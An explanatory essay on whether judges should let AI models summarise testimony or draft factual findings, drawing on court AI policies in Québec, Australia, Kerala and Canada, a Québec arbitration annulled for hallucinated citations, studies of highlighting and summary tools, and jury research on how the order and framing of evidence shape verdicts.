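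The Superior Court of Québec may have had difficulty keeping judges from using AI summaries. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026 in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants. The court had issued the disputed fraud judgment before the pilot began. Court staff configured the assistants to refuse to summarise lengthy texts or draft judgments, but in the final survey, 6 of 19 judges said they had used them to summarise texts or documents. Those texts may have been short, or may not have been evidence, so the answers don't prove that anyone got round the restriction. They do suggest that judges want help with summarising.

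In the same survey, 84% of the judges said the assistants had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence about summaries of facts, because the judges mostly used the assistants to revise and translate text. A judge who never saw a passage left out of a summary would also have no reason to report that the omission had influenced a decision.

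### The rules in New South Wales and Kerala

New South Wales has a stricter rule with fewer exceptions. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which Bell signed in November 2024, cover every court in the state. Under them, judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, to assess or analyse evidence beforehand, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. The guidelines don't mention summaries of testimony, but a cautious judge would probably treat even a descriptive one as analysis of evidence.

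Lawyers in New South Wales have more freedom than judges to use generative AI. Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice* lists chronologies and transcript summaries among the tasks for which lawyers may use it. A judge who couldn't ask a model for a timeline of the spill might therefore read one that the supermarket's lawyers had produced with the same model. The difference has a decent justification, because the injured customer's lawyers can attack their opponent's timeline but might never see the judge's. Still, the restriction does more to protect the judge's own work than to keep model-written narratives away from the factfinder.

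Bell's *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (November 2025) invited comments on the practice note that governs lawyers. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), a guide to the Australian rules, marks that note as under review and still lists the 2024 guidelines for judges. Neighbouring Victoria has since chosen a looser rule. Its Supreme Court bars judges from using generative AI to make decisions but lets them use court-approved tools for assistance, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*.

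In 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy on AI for the district courts below it. Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI by judges* reports that judges there may not use AI to arrive at "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", and may use only AI tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved. The policy clearly bars judges from using AI to draft a finding that the shop knew about the water. It is less clear whether they may use AI to summarize the shop assistant's evidence, which a judge could describe as preparation for a finding.

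Kerala's policy sets stricter rules on supervision. It covers clerks and interns, even when they use their own devices, according to Storyboard18's *No AI verdicts*. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* records that the courts must also keep an audit of every use and of how a person verified the output. Without such an audit, a ban on AI-written findings would be hard to enforce, because a judge can accept a model's draft in private.

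Strict rules also have a drawback, and in India it could be large. The country has more than 50 million pending cases, according to The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC’s new AI policy all about?*. If model summaries would speed up those cases, requiring judges to do this work themselves would make people wait longer for a decision. A defender of that requirement has to show that those people get something worthwhile in return.

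### The right to be heard by the person who decides

Defenders of human drafting usually cite three benefits: a real hearing, reasons that show the judge's thinking, and the discipline of writing. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec discussed all three in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). An arbitrator had rejected a residential care provider's claim for about $1.2 million because it came too late. Sheehan found that the authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning were "hallucinated". He annulled the award after concluding, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result.

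Sheehan cited the old maxim "he who decides must hear", which follows from each party's right to a hearing. On this view, a court has heard a party only if the person who decides the case has listened to that party. Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, similarly requires in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* that the judge who examined a case decide it. A judge who knows the shop assistant only through the line "told manager" has not heard her in any useful sense.

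The best reply is that a trial judge has usually heard the witness and needs the summary to remember the testimony months later. A good summary may be more reliable than hurried notes. Many tribunals also decide cases entirely on paper, so they can hear the parties only by reading what they submit. Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may consult colleagues and use research staff. The right to be heard is therefore a strong argument against reading a summary in place of the evidence, whoever wrote it, but a much weaker one against using a summary after taking in the evidence.

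### Reasons as evidence that the judge did the thinking

Parties can't watch a judge think, so they rely on the written reasons. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Baker* (1999) that reasons let the parties see that the decision-maker considered the relevant issues carefully. Sheehan also quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who says the question is partly whether "the deciding court itself" has offered an acceptable justification, not just whether a lawyer or commentator could supply one.

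Language models make a judge's written reasons less useful as evidence that the judge thought about the case. A clear, well-organised account of the testimony of 80 witnesses used to suggest that somebody had worked through it, but a judge can now get one from a model without reading any of the testimony.

Supporters of drafting can reply that written reasons were never very good proof of a judge's own reasoning, since appeal courts have upheld judgments copied largely from one side's lawyers. The Quebec arbitration also shows that detection depends heavily on carelessness. The arbitrator was caught because he cited cases that did not exist, and if they had been real, his award would probably have stood. Letting a model draft the account does weaken the proof that reasons provide, but telling the parties about it would address at least part of that loss without a ban.

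Sheehan didn't adopt an absolute ban either. He said an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a less important issue. He would look at how serious the breach was and how far it affected the result.

### Writing as a way of finding mistakes

Quebec's Court of Appeal has observed that people who decide cases often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. The Supreme Court said more cautiously in *Baker* that writing reasons may produce a better decision.

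This applies to facts as well as law. A judge who starts to write "the shop knew about the water from 2:15" has to explain how the shop knew. That depends on whether the assistant told Dan, so the judge goes back to the assistant's answer and then to Dan's evidence about the bank. If the same sentence appears in a fluent draft, the judge can approve it and read on. This is probably the best of the three arguments, because even with a perfectly accurate model the judge would lose a chance to notice a doubt.

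The evidence that writing findings exposes weak inferences is judges' experience, which could mislead them. Editing may also expose weak inferences, and many American judges already edit their clerks' drafts. Researchers could compare the two methods by giving judges the same record, asking half to write the findings and half to edit a draft, and counting how many in each group notice that a particular inference is weak.

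The argument also matters more for some facts than others. Writing out the supermarket's address or the date of the fall is unlikely to change anyone's mind. And a judge who writes first and consults a model afterwards, as Birss does, keeps the benefit of writing. The checklist from the Cour supérieure du Québec similarly recommends that judges form their own analysis before they consult the tool, and keep a record of it.

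### If clerks may do it, why not a model?

Judges have long used law clerks and judicial assistants, and this is the hardest fact for the strict argument to explain. The *AI Guidelines* (2024) of the Canadian Judicial Council, which brings together Canada's chief justices, encourage appropriate uses of AI but bar judges from handing the power to decide to anyone else, including clerks, assistants and software. If summarising evidence is part of deciding, a clerk's memo that summarises the evidence breaks this rule just as a model's summary does.

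A defender could accept this and say that judges rely on clerks too much, but most would rather explain how clerks differ from models. A clerk can sit in court and see the shop assistant glance at the supermarket's lawyer, and can later explain why they thought a passage was unimportant. A clerk's blind spots affect only one judge's cases, while a widely used model could repeat the same slant in thousands. These are good reasons to prefer a clerk today, but they concern the quality of the help and the scale of possible errors, which better systems or a choice of several models might change.

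The remaining difference is that a clerk is a person with professional duties, while Quebec's courts stress that AI is not accountable to anyone. Unlike a model, a clerk can lose a job or a reputation, but the parties can't hold the clerk responsible for the ruling either. The judge answers to them in both cases. The comparison with clerks therefore seriously weakens the claim that only judges may summarise the evidence. It has much less force against the narrower claim that judges shouldn't depend on a summary of evidence they haven't taken in, because that claim applies equally to a clerk's memo.

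Having clerks prepare the account also doesn't guarantee that a person writes it. *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, a Canadian Lawyer survey, found that only three courts reported having rules on how clerks may use generative AI. New South Wales tells judges to require staff to disclose any use of it for research or related purposes. A judge who insists on a human account of the facts but doesn't ask clerks whether they used AI may receive a model's draft under a clerk's name.

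## The case for letting models find and order evidence but not tell the story

A judge who writes the factual narrative without a model must still find the testimony first, and in a trial with 80 witnesses the search may take longer than the writing. A third group would therefore let a model search the record, build a timeline and flag conflicting statements. The factfinder, or a named person responsible for the result, would write the narrative.

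In the supermarket case, such a tool might show the judge three passages: the shop assistant's answer about "quarter past two, maybe", her later correction to 2:35, and Dan's evidence that he was at the bank until three. It might note that Dan's evidence may conflict with her claim to have told him. It would not write that the shop knew about the water and did nothing. The judge would have to work out how the passages fit together and put that into words.

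Rodriguez already works roughly this way. He has AI build timelines and look for testimony, but he doesn't use it to draft the findings he files. Quebec's guidelines are stricter about timelines, because the judge must pick the events first, but looser about summaries.

### Why the line falls at retelling

The main argument is that a judge can check evidence a tool has found more quickly than a story it has written. When a tool shows the judge lines 4 to 11 of page 112, the judge can see within seconds what the shop assistant said. If the tool writes "She believes she told the manager", the judge has to read her answer and decide whether "believes" is fair. A sentence such as "Staff were slow to deal with spills that afternoon" might rest on forty pages of testimony from five witnesses, which nobody can check quickly.

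A retelling also needs words that connect the facts. "She told the manager, who took no action" implies that the manager heard her and chose to do nothing, whereas two quotations side by side leave that open. The writer of the sentence is asserting a link between the two facts, and people who hold the middle position want the writer to be someone who can be asked to defend that link. If applied consistently, this requirement would also count against law clerks' private memos.

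Barring the model from telling the story does little about passages that the search misses, such as the one about Dan's trip to the bank. When the search misses a passage, the judge would write a careful account from incomplete evidence.

### Highlighting and summaries compared

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of pointing to evidence with retelling it. It grew out of a small 2021 study by Milda Norkute and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees checked one-sentence AI summaries of complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims. Shading the words of the complaint that had most influenced the model's summary cut the average checking time from 148 seconds to 83. Shading words simply because they also appeared in the summary saved no time.

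Two people are too few to generalise from. They also had to hand in acceptable work, so Norkute and colleagues couldn't tell whether working faster lowered its quality. In interviews, the employees expressed more trust in the summaries that had the shading based on influence, but more trust helps only if the summaries are reliable.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the same tool on 206 students from nine American law schools in early 2022. Each student read three complaints, one about race discrimination at work, one about a company's operating agreement and one about a debt collector's conduct. The researchers randomly gave the students highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither. The students answered factual questions with the text in front of them and then judged whether the plaintiff should win.

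Students without AI took just over 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took under 16 minutes, or 29.7% less, while the summary alone made no difference to the time taken. Students with both saved less time than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for that gap is statistically weak. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in every group, and neither kind of help changed the students' views on who should win.

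The summaries had little chance to help, so this result supports the middle position less than it seems to. Each summary was a single sentence about the general nature of the claim, while the questions were about details such as the state in a company's address. A five-page summary might have helped more, or might have misled people more. The accuracy test was also fairly coarse. It could rule out a difference of about seven percentage points between groups, but it could have missed a smaller loss.

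It is also unclear whether highlighting worked by pointing students to the answers. They were no more accurate on questions whose answers the tool had highlighted, though they may have found those answers sooner. In a parallel study with the same participants, readers divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same proportions with or without highlighting. This eases the worry that highlighting steers readers, but it leaves the time saving largely unexplained.

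The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had both rated the tool's summary fit to publish (58 out of 100 qualified). They therefore didn't test what happens when the tool is wrong. A complaint also gives only the plaintiff's version of events, so the students never had to reconcile conflicting witnesses. Unlike most court staff, the students had no deadline. The tool predates ChatGPT, and current models write much better summaries, so the finding that summaries don't help may not hold today.

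### What the judge sees on the screen

The highlighting result supports a broader argument about design that Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman make in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. They object to the chat window, the format in which most people use language models, because it shows one answer and hides the fact that the model could have produced others. Even a random first answer can also pull a person's later judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring.

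Their main example is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. In a later case he compared many answers from several models. They argue that a better interface would have exposed weaknesses in the trampoline exercise sooner, and would have made the later comparison faster to do and easier for others to follow.

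Newsom was asking about the meaning of words, but the point also applies to facts. Suppose a judge asks a model ten times what the shop assistant did after she saw the water. If she told Dan in four answers and thinks she did in the other six, the judge learns that her evidence needs a closer look. The judge would learn less from ten matching answers, because all of them could leave out Dan's trip to the bank if the search never found it.

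For long documents, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman recommend keeping the whole text on screen and highlighting the important parts. They call this kind of design "AI-resilient", meaning that users can easily notice a model's mistake and recover from it. If the tool fails to highlight "or I was going to tell him", readers can still see those words beside the highlighted ones, but they couldn't see them in a summary that left them out. This is probably the best argument for the middle position, because it holds even when the model selects the wrong passages.

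Highlighting still requires people to read the unhighlighted text. Someone who reads only the highlighted lines of a 250-page deposition is in effect reading a summary made of quotations. The argument also lacks direct evidence from courts. Its three proponents acknowledge that they can't show that chat windows cause misconduct, such as lawyers filing fake citations. They also cite research on a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then asked a model to justify it. Highlighting wouldn't stop a judge from doing that.

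### Checking a file against a fixed list

A tool built at Stanford finds evidence in a case file but goes further than the middle position allows. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, describes the tool, which is designed for debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial. Fewer than 9% of defendants respond in California's debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim, and they may have as little as four minutes to do it.

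The team audited 100 cases in which one California court had granted such a judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 37 of them, the plaintiff should have corrected errors before judgment. Four more should have ended in a smaller award, and another four had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

State law and court procedure set out what the debt buyer must show. For example, a sworn declaration has to support the date of the last payment, and the company must have sued within four years of that date. The software handles each requirement in the same way:

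1. It retrieves four or ten pages of the case file that seem relevant.
2. A model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. The software looks for each one in the original file, substitutes the exact wording and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the quotations.

In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were about a quarter faster and, averaged across requirements, 4.9 percentage points more accurate. The tool helped most when they had to search many pages. On the last payment date, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% and review time fell by a third. Checking the chain of ownership of the debt takes more reasoning. Overall accuracy rose there too, but each group caught only five of the nine defective claims.

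Some of the improvement over current practice might come without AI. In a random sample of 100 requests for judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have ruled out judgment, yet the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds they checked. Even the students without the tool caught most such defects when given ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's staff did not have. The team warns that people may come to rely too much on the tool over weeks or months, and plans a year-long study at the court.

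A strict version of the middle position would forbid this tool, because it recommends a conclusion and writes the reasons. Yet it seems less troubling than a model's summary of disputed testimony. Lawmakers and the court had already decided what mattered, and the model mostly finds a date or an amount and compares it with another. In a case about a wet floor, by contrast, no statute lists a manager's trip to the bank as something to look for. How much a model can safely write may therefore depend more on whether someone has already decided what is relevant than on whether the model quotes or paraphrases.

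### How courts sort these uses by risk

Courts and their advisers tend to sort AI uses by risk, not by whether the software finds evidence or narrates the facts. They often start by separating the work of running a court from the work of deciding cases. Daniel Ho of Stanford's RegLab and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow, found courts already using AI for both, according to The Verge.

The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, has a finer risk scale with four levels. The version reproduced by the R Street Institute, a think tank, rates summarising meeting notes as minimal risk, legal research and drafting opinions as moderate, sentencing recommendations as high, and automated decisions about imprisonment as unacceptable. A court that followed this scale could let a model draft the facts as long as someone actively checked them for accuracy. Because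 research and drafting opinions are at the same level, the scale gives no reason to allow only research, as the middle position would.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, describes another framework that rates research as moderate risk and drafting as moderate to high. Under this framework, risk also depends on use, so a translation tool becomes riskier when people rely on it for a decision. Likewise, an error in a witness summary wastes a few minutes if a judge only uses the summary to find the right page of the shop assistant's deposition, but it may decide the case if the judge writes the finding from the summary.

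Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports on interviews with 13 American judges who had adopted generative AI early. Most of the uses they reported were "lower-risk" tasks, though some judges also used AI to summarise long filings or draft written work. Several said they treat it like an intern and delegate only questions whose general answer they already know. This habit is sensible, but like Rodriguez's better prompt, it depends on the judge already knowing the case.

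The Canadian Judicial Council published the second edition of its AI guidelines for judges on 20 October 2026. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the first edition had shaped their judges' approach. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the emphasis has since moved from warning judges about risks to encouraging them to use AI within limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who tracks court cases involving invented citations, welcomed it because lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks are suitable.

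The Council's approach to disclosure matters most for the middle position. Individual judges won't usually have to disclose their use of AI, just as they don't disclose help from clerks or spelling checkers. When the help is only administrative, organisational or editorial, the judge alone remains responsible for the work. Putting testimony in date order sounds organisational, but a judge might describe a short witness summary that way too. The parties then couldn't tell whether the model had only ordered the evidence or had also written part of the narrative.

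Courts as institutions have to be more open. Mach reports that a court should be ready to explain which AI tools it uses, what they do and how it oversees them. A party could therefore learn that a court has software for summarising testimony, but not whether the judge used it in their case.

### Is a timeline already a story?

Critics of the middle position can point out that a timeline also selects. Here are two for the same afternoon in the supermarket:

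| Short timeline | Longer timeline |
|---|---|
| 2:15, employee sees water | 2:15, later corrected to 2:35, employee sees water |
| 2:40, customer falls | 2:40, customer falls |
| | 3:00, manager returns from the bank |

The short timeline suggests 25 minutes of neglect, while the longer one suggests that an employee had five minutes to act and no manager in the building. Neither contains an opinion or a word like "because" that links events. A judge who wrote the facts from the short version would probably blame the shop, and would have written the account without choosing what went into it.

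Locating and narrating differ only in degree in what they select, since even a search result leaves things out. Their difference in wording is closer to one of kind, because a quotation keeps the witness's "maybe" and a paraphrase replaces it with the drafter's view of how sure she was. A timeline can resemble either a search result or a narrative. An entry that reads "2:15, employee sees water" is a small retelling, while one that gives her full answer, the correction and the page numbers is much closer to a search result. A court that adopted the middle position should probably regulate the form of the entries and not just permit timelines.

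Flagging conflicts also takes interpretation. Dan's trip to the bank contradicts the shop assistant only if she meant that she had told him in person, and she may have phoned. But a missing flag is worse than a mistaken one, because it may leave the judge thinking that the witnesses agree, while a mistaken one takes only a minute to check. So it makes sense to set the tool to flag too much, and to tell judges that an absence of flags doesn't prove that the witnesses agree.

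The surest way to deal with selection is to have the lawyers on both sides choose the passages, with each able to add what the other left out. The software then only has to arrange them. The injured customer's lawyer would put in 2:15, and the shop's lawyer would put in the correction and the bank. This works when both sides have competent lawyers who know the record. But in the debt cases there is usually nobody on the other side, and in many small claims people represent themselves, so the judge or the model has to choose.

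## Does the way evidence is told change the verdict?

Whoever chooses the passages, someone still has to put them in order and connect them. Experiments with mock jurors, who decide a case for researchers rather than a court, suggest that the way evidence is told affects the verdict a good deal. If so, accuracy is not the only serious question about a model's draft. The best-known experiments are by the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who developed the story model. The Open University's *Jury Decision Making* calls it the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

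### How the story model works

According to Pennington and Hastie, jurors don't add up the evidence item by item. They turn it into a story and choose the verdict that fits the story best. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the process into three stages:

1. Jurors build a story. They hear the evidence witness by witness, out of sequence and with gaps. They arrange it into events linked by causes and motives, and fill the gaps from what they know about similar events and about how stories usually go.
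2. They learn the verdict options. In a criminal trial the judge explains these at the end, so jurors get one chance to absorb some abstract definitions.
3. They match the story to a verdict. A juror might have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" is close enough to "unable to escape" for a finding of self-defence. If the story doesn't meet every requirement for a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

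Pennington and Hastie think that jurors disagree mostly because they build different stories. Their theory matters to anyone who reads a summary, because a factual narrative comes with much of the story already built. In the supermarket case, the injured customer's story is that an employee saw the water and told the manager, who did nothing. No witness has said why, so a juror would have to supply a reason, perhaps from memories of busy shops.

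In an essay on the murder trial of the former American football star O.J. Simpson, Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), set out the tests that a juror's story has to pass:

| Test | What it asks | The customer's story |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence does the story account for? | It ignores Dan's trip to the bank |
| Consistency | Does it contradict itself, or evidence the juror believes? | Dan could not have heard a warning in person while he was out |
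| Plausibility | Does it match what usually happens? | Busy shops do leave spills |
| Completeness | Does it have all its parts, including motives? | It needs a reason for Dan to do nothing |
| Uniqueness | Is it the only coherent story available? | The assistant may have meant to tell him and forgotten |

Coverage and coherence determine whether a juror accepts a story. Coherence consists of consistency, plausibility and completeness. Jurors are less sure of a story that lacks uniqueness.

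Simpson's prosecutors told a single story from start to finish, which Marcia Clark presented with a timeline in her closing speech. They had committed early to a detailed account of the police investigation, which let the defence point out many small inconsistencies. The defence offered several stories, including one in which a racist detective planted blood. Hastie and Pennington suggest that this story seemed more plausible to Black jurors, who were more likely to know of real cases of police bigotry. They wrote after the acquittal, with little information about the jurors, and call their analysis speculative, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

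### What jurors add to the evidence

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) showed a filmed murder trial to people from jury pools and interviewed them at length about their verdicts. The jurors described the evidence as a story, and those who chose different verdicts told different stories. Their understanding of the verdict options and the standard of proof did not vary with their verdicts in the same way.

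According to the Geophysical Institute's *Psychology in the Jury Room*, 45% of the events in the stories jurors told to explain their verdicts had not appeared in the testimony. The jurors added these events because the testimony alone did not make sense of what had happened. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the reason, because together they accurately recalled 93% of the facts.

The case concerned a fatal stabbing outside a bar. The testimony did not establish whether the defendant had carried the knife all evening or had gone home to fetch it after an argument. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume he had fetched it, which suggested a planned killing. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry a knife. Anyone drafting a narrative of that evening has to leave the gap open or fill it, and filling it may settle whether the killing was murder.

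People interviewed about a decision may invent a story only because someone asks for one, so Pennington and Hastie tested memory instead. In their experiment, published in 1988 and described in OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), participants read 119 statements drawn from the trial, chose a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed more often to remember sentences that were not on the list but followed from that story. People who voted not guilty made the same kind of mistake in favour of the defence.

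These false memories suggest that a judge who checks a draft from memory could miss its errors. A judge who has settled on the story of the careless manager might "remember" the shop assistant saying plainly that she told Dan and, without checking the transcript, would see nothing wrong with a summary that said so.

The memory test does not show whether the stories caused the verdicts. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge that participants might have chosen a verdict for some other reason and built a story afterwards to justify it. To find out whether stories affect verdicts, they had to vary how easily participants could build a story.

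### The same sentences in a different order

For this experiment, which also appeared in 1988, Pennington and Hastie played a recording to 130 college students. It summarised the stabbing trial in 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and ended with a judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty. Some students heard a side's sentences in story order, the sequence in which the events had happened. Others heard them in witness order, the sequence in which witnesses had given the evidence at the real trial. The prosecution always went first. The percentages who voted guilty were:

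| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same sentences, yet the share who voted guilty ranged from 31% to 78% across the groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 32 students, so any one percentage could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Even so, a 47-point gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

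When both sides' evidence was presented in the same kind of order, the conviction rates were close, at 59% and 63%. A side gained when its own story was easy to follow and its opponent's was not. Software that put both parties' evidence into chronological order might therefore change few verdicts. The danger is greater if the software tells one party's story better, for example because that party filed more briefs, as Rodriguez suspected had happened with his draft ruling.

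Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. The result suggests that an orderly account can make factfinders more confident without making them more accurate, although the experiment couldn't measure accuracy because no verdict was known to be correct.

Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence, so their result is a problem for people who would let a model order the evidence but not narrate it. The students heard each side separately, so the result doesn't fully apply to a timeline, which usually mixes the two sides' evidence. But it is still a reason not to treat ordering evidence as a harmless clerical task.

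Summaries often reach a judge before the evidence does. The closest comparison in this research is an unpublished study that Hastie (1999) mentions in a footnote to *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*. In that study, 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 20 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The result still makes it reasonable to worry about a memo that gives a judge one version of events at the start of a trial.

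A weak version of a party's case may also harm that party more than leaving the case out. In another of Hastie's unpublished experiments, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted after hearing a weak defence story, compared with 42% to 45% of those who heard no defence story. That difference was not statistically reliable, but *What's the Story?* (Hastie, 2008) cites later work by Craig McKenzie and colleagues that found the same pattern. If the pattern holds, a summary that gives the supermarket's case one weak sentence could hurt the supermarket more than a summary that omits its case, and a reader checking for balance might miss the problem because both sides appear.

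Most of this research concerns crime, while the supermarket case is a civil claim. Hastie extended the work by asking 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and not just to compensate. One of the cases involved an employee abducted at a poorly guarded shopping mall. Fifteen students relied mainly on a narrative and three on the legal requirements, while two fitted neither description. Among the students who favoured punishment, greed was the most common explanation for the company's conduct. Only one of the 20 considered every legal requirement in the judge's instructions. The sample is tiny, but a juror in the supermarket case could similarly decide that the shop cared more about sales than about safety, with no testimony to that effect.

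### One judgment at the end, or one after each witness

In one of the three experiments in *Explaining the Evidence* (1992), Pennington and Hastie again varied how easy it was to build a story from the evidence. This changed people's verdicts and how much weight they gave to evidence about a witness's credibility. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every version, so the effect was not due to forgetting.

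The other two experiments compared ways of reaching a decision. People who made a single judgment at the end behaved as the story model predicts. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, their answers fitted a simpler pattern, in which a person keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (what the new evidence suggests − old estimate)

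Suppose a juror starts at 50% on whether the shop is liable and moves 30% of the way toward the probability each new piece of evidence suggests. The assistant's testimony, taken alone, suggests 90%, so the juror moves to 62%. Dan's trip to the bank suggests 20%, which brings the estimate down to about 49%. If the juror hears about the bank first, the estimate falls to 41% and then rises to about 56%. The two orders give different results because the evidence heard last has more influence.

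Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), found that the order of evidence can affect judgments of guilt. They used a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. About half of their 159 participants judged the defendant's guilt after each of eight items of evidence. On average, they put the chance of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. The others judged guilt only after each side's full set of four items, and which side came last made no reliable difference to their judgments.

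Qiao and Lagnado's finding is compatible with Pennington and Hastie's. Qiao and Lagnado changed which side went first, while Pennington and Hastie changed the order of the evidence within each side. A person who waits to hear everything may not be swayed much by who spoke last, but may still prefer the side whose events are easier to follow.

One advantage of judging item by item was that people's estimates of guilt were more consistent with their own assessments of the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to calculate the probability of guilt those answers implied. Participants who judged each item separately gave estimates fairly close to the calculated ones. Those who judged the evidence in two sets, with the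 defence's set last, put guilt at 50% when their own answers implied 63%. They may have found it hard to assign one probability to a whole set of evidence. Another explanation, which Qiao and Lagnado take from the story model, is that people who judge everything together forget or play down evidence that doesn't fit their story.

Most trial judges hear witnesses over days or weeks and decide once, and people rely most on stories under these conditions. If judges read a model's narrative first, it may influence how they hear every witness. Reading it last isn't obviously safe either. A judge who has kept a running view may give the final document extra weight, and one who hasn't may welcome a ready-made story. It is probably best for the judge to take in the evidence, write down a provisional view of each witness, and then read the narrative and compare it with those notes. A warning may also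 help. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) mentions a study in which warning people about first impressions somewhat weakened them. But neither the 1992 nor the 2025 experiments tested whether the timing of reading a narrative of the evidence matters, so this advice is an inference from how participants handled the evidence itself.

### Why a coherent story can be wrong

Suppose the customer's lawyer argues that the manager ignored a warning. For the whole story to be true, five things have to be true:

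- The assistant saw the water at 2:15, and not at 2:35.
- It was the same water that the customer slipped on.
- She told Dan about it.
- Dan understood what she said.
- He chose to do nothing.

If a story makes five independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten claims, it is about 35%. A judge could find every claim in the five-claim story convincing and still be wrong about at least one of them about four times in ten.

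Real events are rarely independent. If the assistant told Dan about the water, she is more likely to have seen it early. When five claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all are true can be as high as 90%, if the claims are either all true or all false, or as low as 50%, if no two can be false at once. However the claims are related, a longer version of a story can never be more probable than a shorter version it contains. "The assistant saw the water before the fall" is at least as likely as "The assistant saw the water before the fall and told Dan, who ignored her."

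People often judge a story more likely when it includes a cause or a motive, because it feels more complete. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher estimates, although their prediction required two events instead of one. The invasion gave them a reason for the break. In the same way, "Dan was too busy to bother" makes the customer's story more persuasive but less likely to be entirely true.

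A defender of stories can fairly reply that factfinders have to compare accounts, and a story that is 59% likely may be much better than any rival. The supermarket's version also has uncertain links. Nor does the customer need to prove every detail. If the staff knew about the water and had time to act, it hardly matters whether Dan was lazy or just distracted. Judges can therefore still use stories, but the arithmetic gives them a reason to identify the few links on which the verdict depends and test each one separately. This is harder to do once a drafter has joined the links into one smooth sentence.

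The Dutch scholars Hans Crombag, Peter van Koppen and Willem Wagenaar studied Dutch criminal cases with doubtful convictions and concluded that courts had accepted good stories with too little support. Their theory of anchored narratives describes how to test such stories. Each important part of a story needs evidence, and that evidence counts only because of a general rule, called an anchor, such as "people usually remember what they told their boss." A careful judge makes the rule explicit and asks whether this case might be an exception.

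The assistant's "I'm pretty sure I told him" looks weaker under this test. She had just come back from a break, and she first said she was going to tell him. She also has a reason to believe she passed the message on, because the accident may be partly her fault if she didn't. A pinpoint citation would help the judge find her words but wouldn't prompt any of these questions. Crombag and his colleagues show how a fully cited account can still rest on an assumption nobody has examined. They concentrated on doubtful cases, so their work can't show how often courts go wrong.

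People's view of the evidence can also change as they decide, as work by the legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak shows. In a 1999 experiment, participants first rated several points of argument in unrelated scenarios, such as whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. They then considered a dispute in which a software company sued an investor over a message he had posted online. Their initial ratings had not consistently favoured either side, but when they rated the points again after choosing a winner, their ratings had moved towards the side they chose.

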